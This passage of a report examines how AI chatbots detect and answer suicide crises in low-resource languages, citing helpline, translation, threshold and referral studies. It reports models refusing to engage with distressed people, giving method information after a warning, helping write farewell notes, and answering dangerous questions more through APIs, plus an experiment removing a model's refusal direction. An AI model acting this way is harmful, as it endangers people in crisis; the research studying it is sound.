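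Questions and buttons are most useful where the language software is weakest, so a service in Khasi should rely on them more than a service in English. They cannot replace the other methods, because they only work if a person in crisis is willing to ask for help or admit to needing it.

### Suicide risk on Lebanon's national helpline

Most research on detecting suicide risk uses social media posts or clinical notes, usually in English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations in Levantine Arabic. The conversations came from Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline, which the organisation Embrace runs with the country's health ministry.

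Embrace's operators record their assessments on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of questions. Its five items on suicidal thoughts run from less to more severe:

1. a wish to be dead;
2. thoughts of suicide without a method;
3. thoughts that include a method;
4. thoughts with some intention to act;
5. thoughts with a specific plan and the intention to carry it out.

Ma and colleagues labeled a call "at-risk" if the operator had marked either of the first two items and "high-risk" if they had marked any of the last three, so a call could be both. They started with 987 transcripts of calls lasting five to ten minutes, but nearly half did not match an assessment record, and others had missing or conflicting answers. That left 383 calls, of which 297 had a clear answer on high risk. The researchers used 80% of these to train the models and kept 60 for the test, including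 18 high-risk calls.

The researchers compared models on the Arabic call transcripts and their English translations. The table shows the main comparison, between AceGPT, a 70-billion-parameter model built for Arabic, and Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model of the same size.

| Model and text | High-risk calls found, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 42 other calls |
|---|---|---|
| AceGPT on Arabic, before training on the calls | 0 | 0 |
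| AceGPT on Arabic, after training | 12 | 3 |
| Llama on English, before training on the calls | 11 | 6 |
| Llama on English, after training | 16 | 6 |

The clearest result is that local examples improve detection. Before training, AceGPT output "no" for all 60 calls, although it was built for Arabic. After training on a few hundred labelled calls, it detected two thirds of the high-risk ones. The "before" rows also show how detection can fail when a service uses a model without this training. These are older open models, and today's best would probably do better, but a deployer can't assume that without testing them.

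The difference between Arabic and English is uncertain because the test included only 18 high-risk calls. The plausible range for sensitivity is 44% to 84% for the Arabic model and 67% to 97% for the English one. Ma and colleagues also tried many models on the same calls, and the best result from many attempts on a small test tends to be partly luck.

Calls with milder suicidal thoughts were harder to classify. The trained models found 29 and 30 of the 39 at-risk calls, but raised 10 and 9 false alarms among the 36 others. Ma and colleagues suggest that people speak fairly directly about a method or a plan, whereas a wish to be dead sounds much like ordinary distress. Another reason may be that operators ask the Columbia questions during the call, so the transcripts presumably contain some of those questions and the callers' answers. A model can then detect a plan by finding where the operator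 asks about one. A chatbot user types her first message before anyone has asked such questions, so the same model might do worse on a chatbot.

The study also shows why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. One small model classified every call as not high-risk and was 70% accurate, because 70% of the test calls were not high-risk. Another model classified every call in the at-risk test as at-risk. It found all the cases but was equally useless, because it did not separate them from the other calls.

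The results for voice notes are uncertain because the researchers did not measure how many mistakes the speech recogniser made, and crying, dialect and overlapping voices all make crisis calls hard to transcribe. The researchers cite studies in Australia and China that tried to classify risk from the sound of the caller's voice, which would avoid the need for a transcript. But people express distress differently across languages, so a detector based on sound would also need local validation.

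### Working in the original language or translating first

Translating messages into English first lets a service use English detectors, which are trained on far more data. But the translation can lose the meaning of an idiom such as *kufungisisa*.

The Lebanese results favour translation more than the main pair of models suggests. That pair differs in both model and language, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of translation. Ma and colleagues also trained five models on both the Arabic calls and their English translations. Four found more of the 18 high-risk calls in English than in Arabic, and the fifth found the same number in both. For example, Llama found 10 in Arabic and 16 in English.

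But the researchers had removed 29 of the 438 call transcripts because their translations were incomplete or garbled, dropping them from both versions to keep the comparison fair. A live service can't drop 7% of its users, so it needs to detect a failed translation and use another method for that message.

A comparison in six languages seems to point the other way. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, took eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, labelled for depression or suicidal thoughts. They machine-translated each post into English and back again, then asked seven models to classify both the original and the retranslated posts. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for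 suicidal thoughts when the models reasoned step by step:

| Language | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, retranslated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Thai | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 in every language and Claude exactly 0.06. The four collections on depression show the same two drops. This is very odd, because translation quality varied greatly. On one measure of how much meaning survived, Portuguese scored 0.86 and Spanish only 0.36. Raihan and colleagues conclude that better translation preserves more accuracy, but these results don't show that. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the drop.

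The study's design also differs from how a service would use translation. The models classified posts that had been translated out of their original language and back, whereas a service that translates first would translate each message once and classify the English. The study is therefore a reason to distrust machine-translated test data, which may misrepresent how people write, but it provides little evidence on whether to translate live messages.

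A service can check both versions and raise an alarm if either looks dangerous. In the Lebanese test, combining the two trained models would have found between 16 and 18 of the high-risk calls and raised between 6 and 9 false alarms, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. If the two versions often give different results for the same phrase, a native speaker should review it, because the translator may be consistently mistranslating an idiom.

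### Learning local expressions from calls in Uganda

Developers of a crisis detector need to know how people talk when they are in trouble. Makerere University's AI Lab in Kampala, which also works with Mirembe hospital in Tanzania, is trying to learn this from recorded calls to Butabika hospital's helpline. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, the lab's scientific head, says in The Guardian's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) that callers are unlikely to say "suicidal" or "depression", since "some of these words don't even exist in our local languages".

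Her team removes identifying details from the recordings, then uses AI to find out how speakers of Luganda, Swahili and other languages describe conditions such as depression and psychosis. The team hopes that software will later check calls for signs of suicide risk so that staff can escalate them or phone the person back. In the longer term, the team aims to build a chatbot that could also work by text message for people without a smartphone. FarajaMH, a separate project funded by Wellcome, plans to build and validate a screening model in English and Swahili.

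Real calls are much better material than invented phrases, but they have gaps. In Kabukye's study of Butabika's earlier service, staff answered 656 calls in Luganda over 18 months, averaging about three minutes each. Only part of those roughly 33 hours of speech would concern suicide. Of the callers surveyed, 60% were looking after someone with a mental health problem and only 18% were patients themselves. A detector trained on calls like these might learn how a sister describes a man who has stopped eating, but miss what the man himself would type. Recordings from a hospital line also leave out people who would never phone a psychiatric hospital, some of whom may prefer a chatbot for that reason.

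Consent is difficult because people phone a helpline to get help, often in no state to think about research. Butabika Hospital (2025) reports that at the launch of the call centre it set up with the university, a representative of Uganda's communications regulator said that sharing patient information requires the patient's consent, and cited the constitutional right to privacy. Neither the hospital's account nor The Guardian's explains how callers give consent. To seek consent fairly, the helpline could play a short notice in the caller's language, let her refuse without losing her place in the queue, and ask again in a later call when she is calmer.

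Even with names removed, a recording can identify someone through their voice or through details such as a story about the only female teacher in a small village. In Lebanon, the helpline kept its recordings on site, where software transcribed them and removed names, places and organisations. The outside researchers received only the text. Other helplines could copy this, though someone who speaks the language should check a sample of the transcripts for details the software missed.

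### Separating the alarm from the answer

A generative chatbot that judges whether a user is in danger while composing its reply may miss a sign of danger when the message also contains a question. For example, a pregnant woman might write, "I can't go on anymore, which vitamins help with tiredness?" The chatbot could give an accurate, kind and well-sourced answer about iron without addressing the possibility that she might be in danger.

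MATRI, a maternal health assistant on WhatsApp in India, makes the two decisions separately (Jha, Jain and colleagues, *MATRI*, 2026). It first checks each message, in English, Hindi or Assamese, for emergencies, including mental health crises and domestic violence. Fixed rules look for explicit phrases. If none matches, the software translates the message into English and measures its similarity to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity above 0.50 counts as an emergency, and one above 0.30 means that the woman should get care the same day. In either case she receives text that experts wrote in advance. Only if the check finds neither does the system look up medical guidelines and let a language model write an answer. A second check examines that answer for signs of elevated risk and can replace it with the experts' text.

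Because the first check is separate, it still works when the system finds the wrong guideline, and clinicians can inspect its rules. Evaluators can also count its mistakes, because each test message has a correct decision, whereas judging a free-form answer takes an expert's time.

To avoid false alarms, MATRI ignores a match if a word such as "not", "no" or "never" appears in the 50 characters before it. This correctly excludes "I do not want to die", but as described, it would also exclude "I have no one left and I want to die". The similarity check might catch that message, which is one reason to use more than one method.

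Jha and colleagues tested the whole system on 150 invented cases in each language, 90 of which needed care.

| Language | Cases needing care that the system escalated | Share of escalations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Hindi | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Assamese | 85.6% | 89.5% |

MATRI escalated 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of the cases that needed care the same day. Of the 45 immediate emergencies in each language, it missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. The cases include bleeding and fevers as well as mental health crises, so these figures don't measure how well it detects suicidal messages.

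The first check made 103 of the 263 escalations, and the check on the finished answer made the other 160. Even if all 103 were correct, the first check alone would have caught only 38% of the 270 cases that needed care. Rules and similarity scores were therefore far from sufficient, and the language model's answers evidently contained useful signs of danger. The best arrangement seems to be a separate decision that can use several sources of evidence, including the answer, without depending on any one of them.

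Changing the model that writes the answers could change how many emergencies the system catches, even if the safety rules stay the same, because most escalations depended on the text of an answer. The offline tests used GPT-4-Turbo, but the service launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The system sent prewritten text in response to 17 of 781 real messages. Three experts also reviewed these 17 and agreed with 15 of the decisions, including all four emergencies. Such a review can reveal false alarms, but finding missed emergencies requires someone to read a sample of the messages that raised no alarm.

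### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a service has 50,000 users a month and 250 of them are in crisis at some point. If each user is counted once, a detector with 92% sensitivity and 98% specificity in English would find 230 of the 250 and raise 995 false alarms. In a low-resource language, with 65% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would find about 163, miss 87 and raise 2,488 false alarms.

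The obvious response is to lower the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Like lowering a questionnaire's cut-off, this catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The table shows a possible result, again with invented figures.

| Detector and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 98% | 230 | 20 | 995 |
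| Low-resource language, original threshold | 65% | 95% | 163 | 87 | 2,488 |
| Low-resource language, lower | 80% | 88% | 200 | 50 | 5,970 |
| Low-resource language, much lower | 92% | 75% | 230 | 20 | 12,438 |
| Low-resource language, higher | 50% | 98% | 125 | 125 | 995 |

The weaker detector can match the English one on crises found or on false alarms, but not on both. It has to flag about a quarter of all users to find 230 crises, and it misses half of the crises if false alarms are kept down to 995. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better detector, which usually means more local examples or a better translator.

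The best threshold also depends on how common crises are. On the Lebanese helpline, 30% of the calls in the high-risk analysis were high-risk, so 16 of the English model's 22 alarms were correct. If the same model performed equally well on the 50,000 users, of whom only 250 (0.5%) are in crisis, it would find 222 of them and raise about 7,100 false alarms. That many false alarms could overwhelm the staff of an open chatbot, even if the detector is useful to helpline operators.

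One way round this is to attach different actions to different scores, as MATRI does. A high score could alert a person immediately, while a moderate one could prompt the chatbot to ask a direct question. Suppose the service uses the lower threshold in the table and asks all 6,170 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide. If 80% of those in crisis and 3% of the others say yes, staff receive 160 real alerts and 179 false ones. This catches almost as many crises as the original threshold, with far fewer false alarms. But the other 40 people in crisis would answer no, so a "no" should lower the priority of an alert without deleting it. The service would also ask nearly 6,000 people who are not in crisis about suicide, which is acceptable only if the question is gentle and easy to answer.

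### The requirement

A deployer should show that the service can detect a crisis in each language it offers, as users actually write and speak it, including indirect expressions, mixed languages and, if the service accepts them, voice notes. The decision to escalate should be separate from the decision about what to answer, and should rely on more than one method. Users should always have a way to ask for a person that doesn't depend on the software interpreting their messages correctly.

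Clinicians and speakers of the language should choose the threshold together, after seeing how many crises and false alarms to expect each week at several settings. The deployer should record their reasons and report sensitivity and specificity for each language, with the number of real crises each figure is based on. An average across languages would hide the 87 people missed in the example. Developers of general-purpose assistants should publish the same figures for the languages they advertise, since an assistant that fails to recognise a crisis will not even suggest a helpline.

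The service also needs a rule for messages it can't process. In the Lebanese study, the researchers counted any output they could not interpret as "no risk", which is reasonable in research but dangerous in a live service. If the software cannot identify the language, has low confidence in its transcript or gets a garbled translation, it should record the risk as unknown and ask the user a simple question they can answer with a button.

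## Replying safely during the conversation

If the detector correctly classifies the message from the student in Kampala and alerts a counsellor, the student is still waiting for a reply. The chatbot's next message may be the only help she gets until the counsellor joins.

### What a safe reply does

The *mhGAP Training Manual for the mhGAP Intervention Guide*, part of WHO's Mental Health Gap Action Programme (mhGAP), teaches nurses and other workers who are not mental health specialists to talk about the person's feelings first and lead from there to the question about suicide. A nurse might say that many people in that situation feel life is not worth living, then ask whether the person has felt this way. If so, she asks how often the thoughts come, whether there is a plan, whether the means are within reach and whether the person has tried before. She also asks what has helped in the past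 and who could offer support. Trainees discuss whether the sample questions suit their own culture and add questions of their own, and a team writing for Luganda or Khasi speakers should do the same.

A chatbot can follow much the same order:

1. Acknowledge what the user said, in her own terms, before offering any advice.
2. Ask directly whether she is thinking of ending her life.
3. If she says yes, ask whether she has a plan, whether she intends to act on it soon and whether she has the means nearby.
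4. Give no information about methods, even if she presents the question as simple curiosity.
5. Offer one thing she can do now, such as going to sit with someone she trusts, and stay in the conversation.

Research has not found that asking someone directly about suicide puts the idea into their head, though many people worry that it could. A vague question such as "Are you all right?" is worse because it is easy to answer politely.

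The third step has to be narrower for a chatbot than for a nurse. The nurse asks how the person would do it because she or a relative can then take the means away. A chatbot can't, and a conversation about one method can easily turn into information about it. The chatbot only needs to ask whether the means are close by and, if they are, ask the user to move away from them or have someone else keep them. Questions about a plan also need a purpose. If a counsellor is on duty, "yes, tonight" moves the alert to the top of the list. If nobody is, a long series of questions may feel like an interrogation that brings no help, and the chatbot should quickly ask whether the user is safe now and who could be with her.

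Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that a service lift its paywalls and usage limits when it detects a crisis, so that nobody is cut off partway through the conversation. A user in Kampala may run out of mobile data first, which is a reason to keep crisis messages short and free of images.

When the immediate danger has passed, the chatbot might help her write a safety plan, a short personal list of her warning signs, things she can do to get through a bad hour, people she can contact and ways to make her surroundings safer. WHO's *Mental Health Gap Action Programme (mhGAP) guideline* (2023) found too little evidence to recommend a safety plan on its own, which is all a chatbot offers if it helps her write one and never mentions it again. The guideline conditionally recommends programmes that combine planning with other elements or with follow-up, based on evidence of very low certainty.

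Another conditional recommendation in the guideline is that health workers consider stand-alone digital programmes as support for people with suicidal thoughts. It is based on four trials of self-help programmes, all in high-income countries, which found small reductions in suicidal thoughts but could not show whether the programmes prevent deaths. WHO adds that the benefits may outweigh the risks where no treatment exists, but that one risk is spending money that could have gone to something more effective.

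### Two replies to the student in Kampala

The student described herself as a load that her family could soon put down. A weak reply, in English translation, might be: "It sounds as if you have a lot on your shoulders! Try writing down your tasks and asking your relatives to share them. A good night's sleep will help too. Would you like me to make you a timetable?"

This reply is friendly and grammatical, and an assessor who hadn't read her message might pass it. But it treats the load as housework and changes the subject to sleep. After hinting at something terrible and getting a timetable in response, she may not hint again.

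A better reply might be: "You said you are tired of being a load on your family, and that soon they will be able to put it down. Thank you for telling me. Sometimes people say this when they are thinking of ending their life. Are you thinking about that?" Buttons below the message are labelled "yes", "no" and "I'm not sure".

The better reply repeats her image without explaining it away. It doesn't tell her that her family loves her, because the chatbot cannot know that. It also allows for an innocent meaning: she may have found a job and be about to support herself. If so, she presses "no", and the question has only surprised her for a moment. If she presses "yes", the chatbot then asks whether she might act on it tonight and whether someone she trusts is nearby. A Luganda speaker would have to write all of this from scratch, particularly the words for ending one's life, which should be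 plain and carry no blame.

### How models reply in a crisis

*Between Help and Harm*, the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, is the most detailed test of what models say to people in crisis. The researchers took English messages from 12 public collections and sorted them into their six types of crisis, though about 60% showed no crisis. Five models answered each message three times, without instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness helped write.

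| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.3% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.8% | 17.5% |

The first column looks reassuring partly because most of the messages were harmless. When messages involved suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's replies and 6.4% of Grok 4 Fast's were harmful. Grok often opened with a warning, such as advice to contact a professional, and then gave the dangerous information. Checking only for a warning or a helpline would not have caught those replies.

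The scores are approximate. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of the human experts' 84% of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini also scored its own replies, but it is unlikely to have favoured them, since their average was the lowest of the five. It lost points mainly for a stock answer saying that it was sorry the user felt this way but could not provide the help they needed. About 27% of its replies to suicidal thoughts scored in the middle of the scale.

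The models' weakness with indirect messages was clearest when someone asked a factual question about injury without saying why. The models tended to just answer it. Some of them could label the same kind of message as a crisis when the researchers asked them to classify it, so recognising danger and responding to it are evidently separate abilities. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues give examples of this failure but don't report how often it happened, and they tested the models only in English.

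### Refusing the method without refusing the person

A chatbot should refuse to explain a method of suicide, but some chatbots refuse to talk to the person at all. If she has just admitted for the first time that she wants to die, this may seem to confirm that she is a burden. It also ends the conversation before anyone has asked whether she is safe, and if she has no other service to turn to, it may end her search for help. Developers can mistake this kind of refusal for caution because a reply like "I can't help with that" contains no bad advice.

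*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,200 English social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the collection of posts, Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B did so with 9% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely did this, but their replies had other faults. Another model checked each reply for 29 problems, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving false information. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts had at least one of these problems.

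The researchers then tried two remedies. They told the models which signs of suicide risk the post contained, or gave them a protocol that clinicians had helped to write. These are the shares of replies to the Reddit posts with at least one problem:

| Model | No help | Told the signs of risk | Given the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
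| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |

Telling Llama about the risk cut its refusals from 13% to 1%, but more of its replies had problems. With the smallest collection, telling Gemma the same thing raised the share of its replies containing inaccurate information from 14% to 63%. It named irrelevant services or recommended steps out of proportion to the danger. Passing only a crisis detector's alert to a chat model could therefore make its replies worse, so the model also needs instructions for what to say.

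The protocol divides messages into three levels. At the highest level, the model says plainly that it is worried, acknowledges the distress in a sentence or two, gives emergency contacts, suggests contacting a trusted person who can be there in person, and asks whether the user is safe. It keeps the reply to about 150 words and offers no coping exercises. At the middle level, it asks about suicidal thoughts and may suggest one brief way of calming down. At the lowest level, it doesn't mention suicide unless the message calls for it. At every level, it must not promise confidentiality or claim to have contacted anyone.

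The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Some of the same researchers developed the list of problems, and the protocol includes instructions to do much of what scores well on that list. Short replies also leave less room for mistakes. The results are still encouraging for small services, because written instructions cost almost nothing and worked on models that can run on an ordinary computer.

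However, nobody should translate the protocol word for word, because its emergency numbers are American and its levels depend on the model understanding the message. The protocol assigns the lowest level to a person who feels like a burden but shows no other sign of risk. If a model understood the first half of the Kampala student's sentence but missed what she meant by putting down the load, it could follow the protocol correctly and never ask her about suicide.

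Goel and colleagues also calculated the refusal direction, which Oppong and colleagues had looked for in Twi and Hausa, from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. None of these requests were about suicide, but the direction still predicted which posts from distressed people Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. When they removed it from Llama, refusals fell from 34% to almost none in a set of posts chosen to include many that Llama had refused. But the share of replies with problems rose from 48% to 72%, and fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide. A small model that seldom refuses in Twi, where the refusal direction is weak, may be just as unsafe as one that refuses too often.

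### Stigma, assumptions and other harms

Most people who confide in a chatbot are not suicidal, but a reply can still harm them, for example by making them ashamed of needing help. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same questionnaires about mental illness in English and Chinese. Both models' answers showed more stigma in Chinese on most of the questionnaires. On a five-point scale of how much seeing a therapist would damage one's self-respect, GPT-4o averaged 2.3 in English and 2.9 in Chinese.

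The language also affected practical judgements. When Xu and Hu asked the models to find stigmatising remarks in conversations, Qwen3 caught 55% of them in English and 44% in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of depression in 43 social media posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English. Xu and Hu suggest that the models pick up attitudes from the societies where people write each language. That is possible, but translating the posts from English into Chinese may have softened them, and developers may do more safety training in English. These gaps appeared even though Chinese has vast amounts of digital text, so more data alone will not guarantee equal treatment. In Khasi or Twi, differences in attitude could add to misunderstanding, but nobody has run comparable tests in either language.

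A reply can also give someone the wrong explanation for their suffering. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to otherwise identical English posts. The six models mentioned crisis services about equally often whatever the identity, but some treated the added identity as the cause of the distress. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 14% of immigrant posts in one collection and 34% in another. In one pair of replies, a writer's "financial worries" became "your immigration status". Overall, only 2% to 4% of replies to people from marginalised groups contained such mistakes, and instructions from clinicians reduced this to below 1%.

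In this study, the writer stated their identity, so the models did not have to guess it. But a message in Luganda or Levantine Arabic reveals something about its writer even without such a statement. A chatbot might assume from the language that a Syrian student who is failing chemistry is suffering from the war. Testers can check for this by sending the same problem in two languages and comparing the chatbot's explanations.

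Agreeing with a delusion is another danger. If a man writes that his neighbours are sending him threats through the radio, the chatbot shouldn't confirm it, and arguing with him is unlikely to help. It can say that this sounds frightening, ask whether he is sleeping and whether he feels he must act against anyone, and encourage him to see someone he trusts. Local clinicians need to help write these replies, because a woman who says her late grandmother speaks to her may be describing a belief that everyone around her shares. Goel and colleagues cite research that linked heavy chatbot use to psychosis risk, but this doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis, since people who are becoming unwell may use chatbots more. They also cite simulations in which conversations with a chatbot amplified delusional language.

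Studies also raise concerns about emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people, which are hard to reconcile with the advice to stay in the conversation. A chatbot should stay while a user is in danger, but otherwise it should let the user end the conversation. It should never claim to understand the user better than their friends do. A script can easily include a question about whether the user has talked to anyone else this week.

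Standard advice about family can be dangerous too. WHO's training manual lists relatives, religious leaders and faith among the things that may protect someone from suicide, and often they do. But it also describes a 25-year-old woman whose mother is pressing her to marry a man she doesn't love. She has a specific plan to kill herself and begs the health worker not to tell her family. If a chatbot suggested talking to her mother, it would send her to the person she fears. If it told her to leave home, it might ignore that she has no money and nowhere to go. It should ask whom she feels safe with before suggesting anyone, and bring up prayer or a pastor only if she has mentioned her faith. If she shares a phone, it should also ask whether someone else might read the messages, and show her how to hide or delete them.

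### Fixed or generated text

A service can send crisis messages that people wrote in advance, or let the model write them. The studies above do not compare the two, and most focus on English. Faria and colleagues report that earlier research on AI and mental health in Bangladesh dealt mainly with detecting problems, with little or no work on replies. The choice therefore has to be based on the errors each kind of message is likely to contain.

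A fixed message that native speakers and clinicians have checked stays the same when the developer updates the model. But it can sound cold, as testers of the Hong Kong chatbot found when hotline details suddenly replaced the conversation. A user who gets the same paragraph twice will realise that nobody has understood what she wrote. Generated text can respond to her situation, but in a low-resource language it may contain an insulting word for suicide, and nobody checks the text before she reads it.

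When the model handles a language poorly, the safest compromise is to write the most important sentences in advance and leave a gap for the user's own words. In the better reply to the student, the service copies her phrase into the first sentence, and the rest is prewritten. If her message is long or mentions a method, the service uses "what you have just told me" instead, so that it doesn't repeat the method. Perhaps twenty short messages would cover the question about suicide, the likely answers and a few variations, and a small group of readers could check them all in a day.

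| Situation | What the service sends |
|---|---|
| No sign of risk, in a language that has passed local tests | Generated text |
| A possible sign of risk | The user's words, then the fixed question about suicide |
| She answers "yes" or "I'm not sure", or doesn't answer | Fixed text until a person takes over |
| She answers "no" | Generated text again, while the alert stays open at a lower priority |
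| She asks about a method | Fixed text that declines to discuss it and asks whether she is safe |
| The software can't identify her language, or the model replies in another one | A fixed question with buttons, in the languages she is likely to read |

If no one is on duty, the chatbot may have to rely on prewritten messages until morning. The service should tell the user this, give them a contact that is available now, and arrange a time to check on them. It shouldn't return to ordinary chat just because the user has changed the subject, since people often do that after saying something painful.

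In a language where the model has done well in tests with local speakers, it can write the acknowledgement itself, following a protocol that local clinicians have adapted. The question about suicide and the contact details should still be prewritten. Developers of general-purpose assistants cannot script whole conversations in hundreds of languages, but they too can pay people to write and check twenty messages in each language they advertise.

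## Escalating to a person and referring to local care

Suppose the student in Kampala presses "yes" when the chatbot asks whether she is thinking of ending her life. The chatbot can keep messaging her for a few minutes, but then she needs a person. The service must decide in advance who that person will be and how to reach them.

### Five ways to bring in a person

The simplest step is to show the user a phone number. This costs the service nothing and leaves the decision to her, but she has to find phone credit, make the call and start her story again with a stranger. Such calls seem to help. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, cite a study of 1,085 suicidal callers to an American helpline, who were less hopeless by the end of the call and still felt better at follow-up. But suicidal crises often ease by themselves, so the calls may not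 explain all of the improvement.

The service can also connect the call. A button might dial the number for her, or a staff member might phone her, bring in a helpline counsellor and stay on the line until the two are talking. She then doesn't have to start again, and the service pays for the call.

A third option is to alert the service's own staff, who can read what she wrote and reply in the same chat. This suits someone who can't speak aloud because her sister is asleep in the next bed, but it works only if a staff member on duty reads Luganda.

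A trusted person may reach a user at risk of suicide or self-harm within ten minutes and take away whatever they planned to use, which no helpline can do. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, reports proposals that chatbots ask users whether to add a trusted relative's contact details. Users should be free to name a friend or a nurse instead, because a relative may be the cause of their distress.

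The last option, for someone who has already hurt herself or is about to, is to call emergency services. Whoever calls needs her location, which a chatbot usually doesn't have, and an ambulance has to be able to reach her. In many places a neighbour with a car can get her to a hospital faster, so the service also needs the address of the nearest one that treats emergencies at night.

Software should not contact relatives or emergency services unless a person has decided that it should. In the earlier example of a detector in a low-resource language, only 163 of the 2,651 alarms in a month were real. If each alarm sent a message to the user's mother, about 94 of every 100 messages would be mistakes.

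### Matching the step to the risk

A service needs only a few risk levels. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, chatbots agreed fairly well with experts about the lowest and highest risks but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. The level should therefore depend mainly on the user's answers to direct questions, and staff who are unsure between two levels should choose the more serious one.

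| What the user has said | What the service does | Consent | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is distressed but answers "no" about suicide | Shows a number and the help button | Not needed | In the same reply |
| She thinks about suicide but has no plan or intention | Offers to connect a call now or book one | She agrees to the call and chooses the time | Offer in the same reply, call within 24 hours |
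| She has a plan or intends to act, or stops replying after a warning sign | Alerts staff, who offer a call and ask about a trusted person | Staff may read the conversation, but ask before contacting anyone else | Staff reply within 15 minutes |
| She has hurt herself or is about to | Staff phone her and arrange the fastest safe medical help | Staff ask, but may act without consent to save her life | Staff reply within 5 minutes |

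The time limits are sensible starting points rather than research findings. A service that can't meet them at night should tell users so before they start writing.

The service should handle most of the consent process at sign-up, when the user is calmer. A few sentences in her own language can explain who may read her messages and when staff would act without her permission. The service can then ask for a trusted person's number, a safe time to phone, and what the caller should say if someone else picks up. Relationships change, so it should ask again every few months.

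Acting without consent is harder to justify. If users hear that the service sent someone to a user's home against her will, they may stop telling it the truth. But a user who has taken an overdose may soon be unable to answer. A reasonable rule is that staff may override a refusal only if the user's life is in immediate danger and the help they can send is likely to leave her safer. If there is time, a second staff member should agree first.

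### How existing chatbots refer people

Few chatbots come close to this. In 2025, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots, including 24 intended for mental health care. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that the researchers rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for a different country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the wrong numbers were American, and that only just over half of the apps gave the right number even after the researchers entered their location.

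Matching a country to a phone number takes a short table and no understanding of language, so this failure suggests that nobody had checked. Newer models are safer in other ways. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations, the nonprofit Transluce found leading models far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide, but most would still help a visibly distressed user write a farewell note.

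A model that refers people well in its developer's app may not do so inside another organisation's service. Small services often rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which bypasses the developer's app and some of its safeguards. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 English questions about suicide, 100 times each through both the app and the API. Clinicians had sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be.

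| | Through the API | In the developer's app |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to very-high-risk questions | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| Direct answers to high-risk questions | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Share of all these direct answers that included a referral | 64.4% | 73.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly answered one of the most dangerous questions every time through the API but never in the app. GPT-5.3, by contrast, answered the very-high-risk questions more often in the app (35 times) than through the API (once in 600 attempts).

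The researchers sent questions through the API without giving the model any instructions, and they expect results for services that add instructions to fall somewhere between the two columns. The referral figures exclude refusals and include referrals whether or not anyone could have used them. Still, a charity in Kampala that builds on an API can't rely on the model to add a helpline. Its software should insert the contact from a list that the charity maintains.

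Knysh and Pohrebniak looked more closely at what users can do with the contacts they get. Three psychologists scored the crisis support in six commercial apps on iPhones, and the average was 24.9 out of 65. Wysa scored highest, at 40.3, and Replika lowest, at 13. For helplines and emergency services alone, the average was 3.6 out of 13. Youper sent links that did nothing when tapped, and one that worked led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines. Wysa let users list supportive people but stored no phone numbers for them. None of the six apps made crisis contacts available offline or told users which languages a helpline spoke.

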